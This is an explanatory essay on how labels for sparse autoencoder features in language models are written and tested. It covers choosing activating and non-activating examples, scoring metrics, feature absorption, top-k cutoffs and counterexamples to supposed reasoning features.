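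In the missing experiment, researchers would label the same 500 features under four conditions, showing the labeler either the strongest or varied activating passages, with or without close non-activating ones. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, writing the 2,000 labels and running a detection test on each with 200 passages would cost roughly $25, excluding the cost of collecting activations. The detection test would also need close non-activating passages, or it would miss most of the improvement. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a suitable test set, with 20 activating passages, 10 that don't activate the feature at all, and 10 near misses.

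Labels that are too broad can also distort conclusions about the world. Dugan and colleagues describe how Movva and colleagues used SAE features to generate hypotheses about data. One feature, labeled "mentions being surprised or shocked", predicted how much readers engaged with news. If that feature responded only to a few stock phrases in headlines, the hypothesis would be broader than the evidence supports.

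### Revising labels with counterexamples

Researchers can look for counterexamples to a draft label instead of choosing non-activating examples before the labeler starts. OpenAI tried this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced the scoring method that Gao and colleagues later criticized. GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. For some of them, it then suggested possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing how the neurons responded.

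According to OpenAI's summary, revising the labels raised their scores, but the summary doesn't give the size of the increase. The higher scores also don't show that the revised labels were more precise, because the scoring method could give a high score to a label that was too broad. At the time, OpenAI judged GPT-4's labels to be worse than people's.

He et al. use a similar idea to train a labeler. The labeler receives the feature's direction inside the network instead of example texts. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, then suggests several labels for each new feature. Another language model writes texts to fit each label, and the label's score is the feature's strongest activation on any of those texts. They train the labeler to prefer the highest-scoring label over a plausible one that scored lower, then repeat the process with the improved labeler.

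One feature was first labeled "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written based on that label activated the feature. After two rounds of training, the label referred to shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and to the cancellation and fate of ships. All of the texts written based on the new label activated the feature.

But this kind of training doesn't directly penalize labels that are too narrow. A labeler that wrote "*stop* after *don't*" could get the highest possible score, because no one would check "won't stop". The ship feature may also activate on merchant ships, but texts about the Royal Navy can't show that. A label that is too broad can also score high, because only the strongest activation counts. If one of several texts for "the word *stop*" happened to contain "don't stop", the label could score high even if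 the feature didn't activate on any of the others. Moreover, He and colleagues' main evidence of improvement comes from the same kind of test that they used for training.

To find misses, someone has to look for activating inputs that the label doesn't cover. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) concludes that one feature responds to words such as "cube", "category" and "accurately". The feature's strongest activations came from passages that explained algebra or planned an answer, so it might be mislabeled as a reasoning feature. It also activated strongly on "The sculpture consists of a large cube resting on a wide rectangle", which involves no reasoning.

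The paper treats the feature as a detector of reasoning, so it calls the sculpture sentence a false positive. For someone testing the label "reasoning", the sentence is a miss, because the feature activates on text that the label doesn't cover. Non-activating examples alone would not have revealed this miss.

### What carries over to people

Some of these results depend on what is on the page, so they should apply to people too. If a page leaves out "Buffy", neither a person nor a model can learn from it that the feature activates on that name. If nothing on the page contradicts "web development", the labeler has to rule it out some other way. It is harder to predict how often people would make each mistake.

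In a comparison by Paulo and colleagues, human labels for 100 features were similar in quality to Llama 3.1 70B's labels, with the same median detection score of 0.74. People and models also find similar features easy in the intruder task. But neither result shows that they would respond the same way to a different choice of examples.

The number of examples could matter more for people than for Llama, whose median detection score was 0.71 with 10 activating passages, 0.72 with 20, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. A language model can process forty passages, or 1,280 tokens, together. A person can read that much but would find it hard to keep every passage in mind while comparing them. Reading fewer passages makes it easier to miss an uncommon pattern. If a pattern makes up 5% of a feature's activations, 10 random activating examples have a 60% chance of missing it, compared with 13% for 40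 examples. Choosing examples from different activation levels may therefore matter more for a person who has time to read only ten than for a model.

People may also pay less attention to non-activating examples. In the laboratory experiments, they were often reluctant to use non-members until they had practiced or received instructions. A language model might use non-activating examples better, or it might underuse them too. If models use them well, an experiment with models would overestimate how much the examples help untrained people. For a fair test with people, researchers should therefore explain to participants what the non-activating examples are for.

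People and models also both start with expectations. One expert in an earlier study rejected good labels after reading a misleading summary, and a model's first guess might influence its later revisions in a similar way. But people's knowledge varies more than models' from one feature to the next. A programmer who uses Dart might recognize the Dart feature immediately, while someone who has never written code might not get beyond "programming", however many activating examples they see. Seeing a non-activating HTML template would at least show them that this label is too broad, even if they couldn't name the language.

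## Tests of labels against random and similar non-activating examples

A label like "programming" for the Dart feature could pass a test with hundreds of non-activating texts if none of them contained code. Many researchers still draw these texts at random, but some look for ones that a plausible label might wrongly cover.

### Sampling from what a label covers

In 2023, Huang and colleagues checked labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose 300 neurons at random from the top 0.6%, a group of about 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's own test.

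To look for false alarms, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each label, put them into sentences, and ran the sentences through the model. To look for misses, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They also checked the sentences by hand and removed mistaken or ambiguous ones.

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, even though these were some of GPT-4's best-scoring labels. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and another, whose label was about reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" but not "herself". This precision measure weights everything GPT-3.5 listed equally, so precision on ordinary text could be higher or lower.

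OpenAI's test could easily miss labels that are too broad because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with strong activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If 1 passage in 10,000 contains "2001", five random passages have only a 0.05% chance of including one.

GPT-4's labels from 2023 are weak evidence of how well current models label features, but researchers still use small random samples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports a detection test with ten random non-activating sentences per feature. The broad label in the theory section needed about 770 random examples for an even chance of a contradiction. With ten, the chance would be 0.9%.

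### Scores that barely change when a label is wrong

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores fall when a label becomes too narrow or too broad. They used neurons whose concepts they knew or could closely match, and a list of the inputs that showed each concept. In the *missing labels test*, they removed a random half of the list. In the *extra labels test*, they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long. A score passed if it fell noticeably in both tests for more than 90% of the neurons.

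The table shows how these changes affect a perfect label's scores, which start at 1, for a feature that activates on 1 input in 10,000. The last column gives Oikarinen and colleagues' verdicts, based on many neurons from vision and language models.

| Score | Half the inputs removed | Number of inputs doubled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | fails extra labels test |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | fails missing labels test |
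| Accuracy | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | fails both |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.99995 | fails extra labels test |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.67 | 0.67 | passes |
| Intersection over union | 0.5 | 0.5 | passes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | passes |

The detection tests described earlier measure balanced accuracy when they use equal numbers of activating and random non-activating passages. In such a test, a label that is wrong for half of the inputs it covers would lose only 0.00005 points.

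Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores, and five passed: the three in the table, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The failures mostly involved rare concepts. In their analysis of idealized neurons, every score except recall could detect the extra inputs when the concept appeared in more than 10% of the data.

The extra labels test makes a label too broad by having it cover random extra inputs, but real labels that are too broad usually name a wider category, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to pets. When Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real wider categories, the results were essentially the same.

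A better score doesn't help if the test uses the wrong inputs. Correlation passed when the researchers sampled evenly from all inputs, but failed when they used 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones, as OpenAI's method does on a smaller scale. For the feature in the table, 25 random inputs have only a 0.25% chance of including one that the doubled label wrongly covers. F1 would have the same problem, since the doubled label would score about 0.99995 on a balanced test with random non-activating inputs.

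The researchers also checked how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known functions. Correlation averaged 0.88 with even sampling and 0.66 with the mixture of strong and random inputs (1 is perfect, and random guessing is close to 0).

### Finding similar non-activating texts

Sampling inputs evenly is impractical for a feature that activates on 1 input in 10,000, so researchers need another way to find false alarms. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones. They argue that machine-written labels tend to be too broad and to fail to account for features that respond to several unrelated things. The similar sentences refuted wrong labels more effectively and exposed biases in existing methods. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive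 Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reports that the bias they described in detection tests is toward recall.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also changed how labels are written. Their format divides a label into components, and their labeler uses a tree-based method to refine its labels repeatedly. Both changes improved the labels. Components could also make errors easier to locate. Suppose a label has one component for academic citations, one for Korean text and one for recipes. If the feature doesn't activate on recipes, the labeler can delete that component and keep the others.

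Choosing non-activating texts by similarity in meaning may miss some false alarms. If a feature activates on "don't stop singing" and its label is "the word *stop*", a text with a similar meaning, such as "keep singing", can't count against the label because it doesn't contain the word. "Bus stop" can count against it, although it has little to do with singing. The non-activating texts need to resemble the activating ones in whatever property the label mentions.

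Similar non-activating texts can also come from other features in the same SAE. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used texts that did not activate the feature but did activate another feature with a similar direction inside the model. They tested labels for SAEs from eight language models. One model wrote each label from up to 30 activating examples, ten of them the strongest and the rest from across the activation range. A second model then judged how likely each new text was to activate the feature, and the two models also swapped roles.

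Their score is the probability that the judge gives a random activating text a higher rating than a random non-activating one, so guessing would score 0.5. These are the averages across the eight models, for 100 randomly chosen features in each standard SAE:

| Labeler and judge | Random non-activating texts | Texts that activate a similar feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen labels, Mistral judges | 0.79 | 0.68 |
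| Mistral labels, Qwen judges | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Scores fell for every model in both arrangements, and the labels lost 30–40% of their advantage over guessing. This is strong evidence that tests with random texts make labels look better at predicting activations than they are. The labelers saw only activating examples, so the results can't show whether similar non-activating examples would have helped them.

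The choice of texts can also change which method seems better. Delisle and Tan's main proposal is to train SAEs after removing a single direction that can dominate the model's internal state. When Mistral labeled the 100 most important features of GPT-2, this change raised the score from 0.665 to 0.715 on random texts but lowered it from 0.629 to 0.619 on the harder texts. When Qwen did the labeling, the new SAE did much better on both kinds of text.

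#### When many features share a label

People's labels may also be too vague to separate similar features. McCann reanalyzed labels that experts had written for 722 features of two language models. The labels averaged three words, and only 235 of them were different. The most common, "plural nouns", described 101 features in 18 layers.

Features in different layers could activate on the same words, so sharing a label isn't always a mistake. But if two features activate on different inputs, one label can't be exactly right for both. The experts seem to have known that some of their labels were imprecise. Of the 70 features with additional notes, the notes for 39 include qualifications such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". The notes for some features labeled "plural nouns" mention algebra or scientific contexts.

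McCann proposes testing each label on pairs of texts. One text activates the feature but not a similar feature, and the other does the reverse. A judge sees only the first feature's label and has to say which text is more likely to activate that feature. If both texts contain plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" doesn't help the judge choose, so accuracy should be about 50%. McCann estimates that testing a label against eight similar features, with four pairs for each, would cost roughly 32 times as much as a detection test. McCann has not yet tried the method with a judge.

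### When the feature is at fault

A text that activates a similar feature can be a misleading test, because the two features may have divided one concept between them. This may have happened with the feature from an earlier section that seemed to activate on words beginning with "sta", but not on "state". The label "words beginning with *sta*" would then produce a false alarm on "state", although it describes the pattern well.

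*Feature absorption* can produce such exceptions. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that does not activate on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead. This happens because training rewards an SAE for using few features and small activations.

Suppose that one feature represents words beginning with "sta" and has direction d₁, and that another represents the word "state" and has direction d₂. The directions are at right angles and have length 1. At the word "state", the part of the model's internal state that these features need to reproduce is

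x = d₁ + d₂

The SAE can reproduce x by activating both features at a strength of 1, for a total activation of 2. But training can also change the direction of the "state" feature to (d₁ + d₂)/√2, so that it can reproduce x by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This is just as accurate, with less total activation and one fewer active feature. The "sta" feature then no longer needs to activate on "state", although it still activates on "station" and "static".

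Researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. The exceptions it creates to a feature's usual pattern can seem arbitrary to a labeler because they depend on which other features the SAE learned.

#### Measuring gaps without a label

Tian and colleagues measured such gaps in the experiment described at the start. For each feature, they gave 15 activating passages to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it for ten similar ones. They call the share of these new passages that activate the feature its *sensitivity*. The term here describes the feature rather than a rater.

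Most features had high sensitivity, but 23 of the 1,347 that had seemed highly interpretable activated on at most a fifth of the new passages. The researchers kept only 2,061 of the initial 10,000 features because the others were too rare or didn't activate reliably on shortened passages, so the results may not apply to the rarest features.

To check whether the new passages were good imitations, people compared them with activating examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that did not activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did. Only one of the 62 non-activating passages seemed unrelated.

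This suggests that the features are often at fault. However, the raters had only activating examples for comparison, so they could have missed a real difference. For example, if a feature responded to "stop" only after a negation and the raters hadn't noticed the negations, they might have rated a passage with "please stop" as indistinguishable too.

#### Features near the cutoff

Other gaps occur because, in SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, a feature can switch off when others overtake it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied this by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the features active on the original stayed active. In SAEs for GPT-2, features that activated on 0.5–5% of tokens stayed active 65% of the time when k was 32 but 50% when k was 128. Features closest to the cutoff switched off in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6%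 for those farthest above it.

The number of features in the SAE made little difference in this experiment, but Tian and colleagues found that larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity across seven SAE types. The results may differ because Tian and colleagues' largest SAEs had about a million features, while the SAEs in this experiment had at most 12,288.

A feature that switches off after a paraphrase may still be reliable. For example, a feature for the word "stop" should switch off when someone rewrites "don't stop" as "keep going". Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may respond to details of wording that a paraphrase changes.

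### Telling a bad label from a patchy feature

If a false alarm occurs because the feature follows a narrower rule than the label describes, the labeler should find that rule. But if the feature has unpredictable gaps, looking for a rule could make the label worse.

One way to distinguish these cases is to have a language model write two sets of texts, one from the label and one from the activating examples without the label:

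| Texts from the label | Texts from the examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rarely activate the feature | usually activate it | the label is too broad or wrong |
| rarely activate the feature | rarely activate it | the feature is patchy, or follows a rule that both sets miss |
| usually activate the feature | usually activate it | few false alarms, though the label may be too narrow |

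Tian and colleagues saw a sign of the first pattern in preliminary experiments. When they added machine-written labels to the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the features. After reading some of them, they suspected the labels were sometimes too general.

If both sets of texts fail, the labeler can look for something the failures have in common, write a narrower label, and test it on new texts. Suppose the "stop" feature doesn't activate on "bus stop", "please stop" or "stop sign". The label "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" explains all three failures and also predicts that "never mind the stop" won't activate the feature while "we won't stop" will. If such predictions keep succeeding, the old label was too broad, but if they do no better than the old label's predictions, the feature is probably patchy. The test needs new texts because any short list of failures is likely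 to have something in common by chance.

The labeler can also check whether a similar feature activates on the texts where the label failed, which would suggest absorption. If the SAE has a cutoff, someone who can see the feature's scores before the cutoff is applied can check whether the feature only just missed it.

If a feature activates on only some of the examples that fit a pattern, the label should give the pattern and any exceptions the labeler has confirmed, such as "words beginning with *sta*, except *state*". If the exceptions have no clear pattern, the labeler could write "names of fruit (activated on 12 of 20 test passages)". That label is still too broad, but readers know roughly how far to trust it. The exceptions or the count should go in the label itself, because people and programs that use only the label won't see a separate note.

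A labeler who generalizes from one close non-activating example can make a label worse, especially when the feature activates inconsistently on similar words. Someone who sees that "state" doesn't activate the "sta" feature might write "words beginning with *sta*, except political terms". That label is too narrow if the feature does activate on "statute" and "statesman". Testing a few related words would show whether the exception extends beyond "state".

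### Counterexamples to "reasoning" features

The largest search for counterexamples concerns features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers often find these features by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. But the two kinds of text differ in many other ways. For example, worked solutions often contain words like "wait" and "let", so a feature for one of those words could look like a reasoning feature.

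Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested such features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The "cube" feature in the previous section comes from another version of the same paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text and inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into passages without reasoning.

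This significantly increased the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination. Some of these increases were small. In the combination with the lowest share, 45%, only 23 of the 100 features showed a large increase.

For up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexamples. The first kind contained no reasoning but should activate the feature if the guess was right, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay". The second kind paraphrased strongly activating passages, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. One paraphrase, which began "Let's assume x is a rational number", did not activate the feature.

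For the label "reasoning", the coffee machine is a miss and the rational number is a false alarm. A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted if it activated the feature at less than a twentieth of that maximum. The search stopped after finding three of each kind or after ten rounds. None of the 248 features tested this way met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

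They also offer a theoretical reason to expect this result. Suppose an SAE's penalty reduces every activation by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. If a recurring cue such as "wait" has a strength of 1 in a single direction, it keeps an activation of 0.8. If the varied wording of the reasoning has the same overall strength but spreads evenly over 100 directions, it has a strength of only 0.1 in each, and the SAE drops all of it. The calculation is idealized, but it shows how an SAE could keep a cue for reasoning and lose much of the rest.

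The criteria were strict, since a determined search could find three counterexamples of each kind even for a label that is right 95% of the time. But these features were weak detectors to begin with. Across the main combinations, their average activations on reasoning and other text differed by 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations. If the activations followed two normal curves of equal spread, then even at the larger difference, a cutoff halfway between the averages would catch only 70% of the reasoning passages and would also accept 30% of the others. SAE activations don't follow normal curves, so this is only a rough guide.

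Patchiness could explain some of the false alarms, since a paraphrase that keeps the meaning can still switch off a feature near a cutoff, but it can't explain why a complaint about a coffee machine activated a supposed reasoning feature. Explaining that activation requires a different label, perhaps one about conversational openings like "Okay". The results also don't rule out reasoning that is spread over many features, which no label for a single feature could describe.
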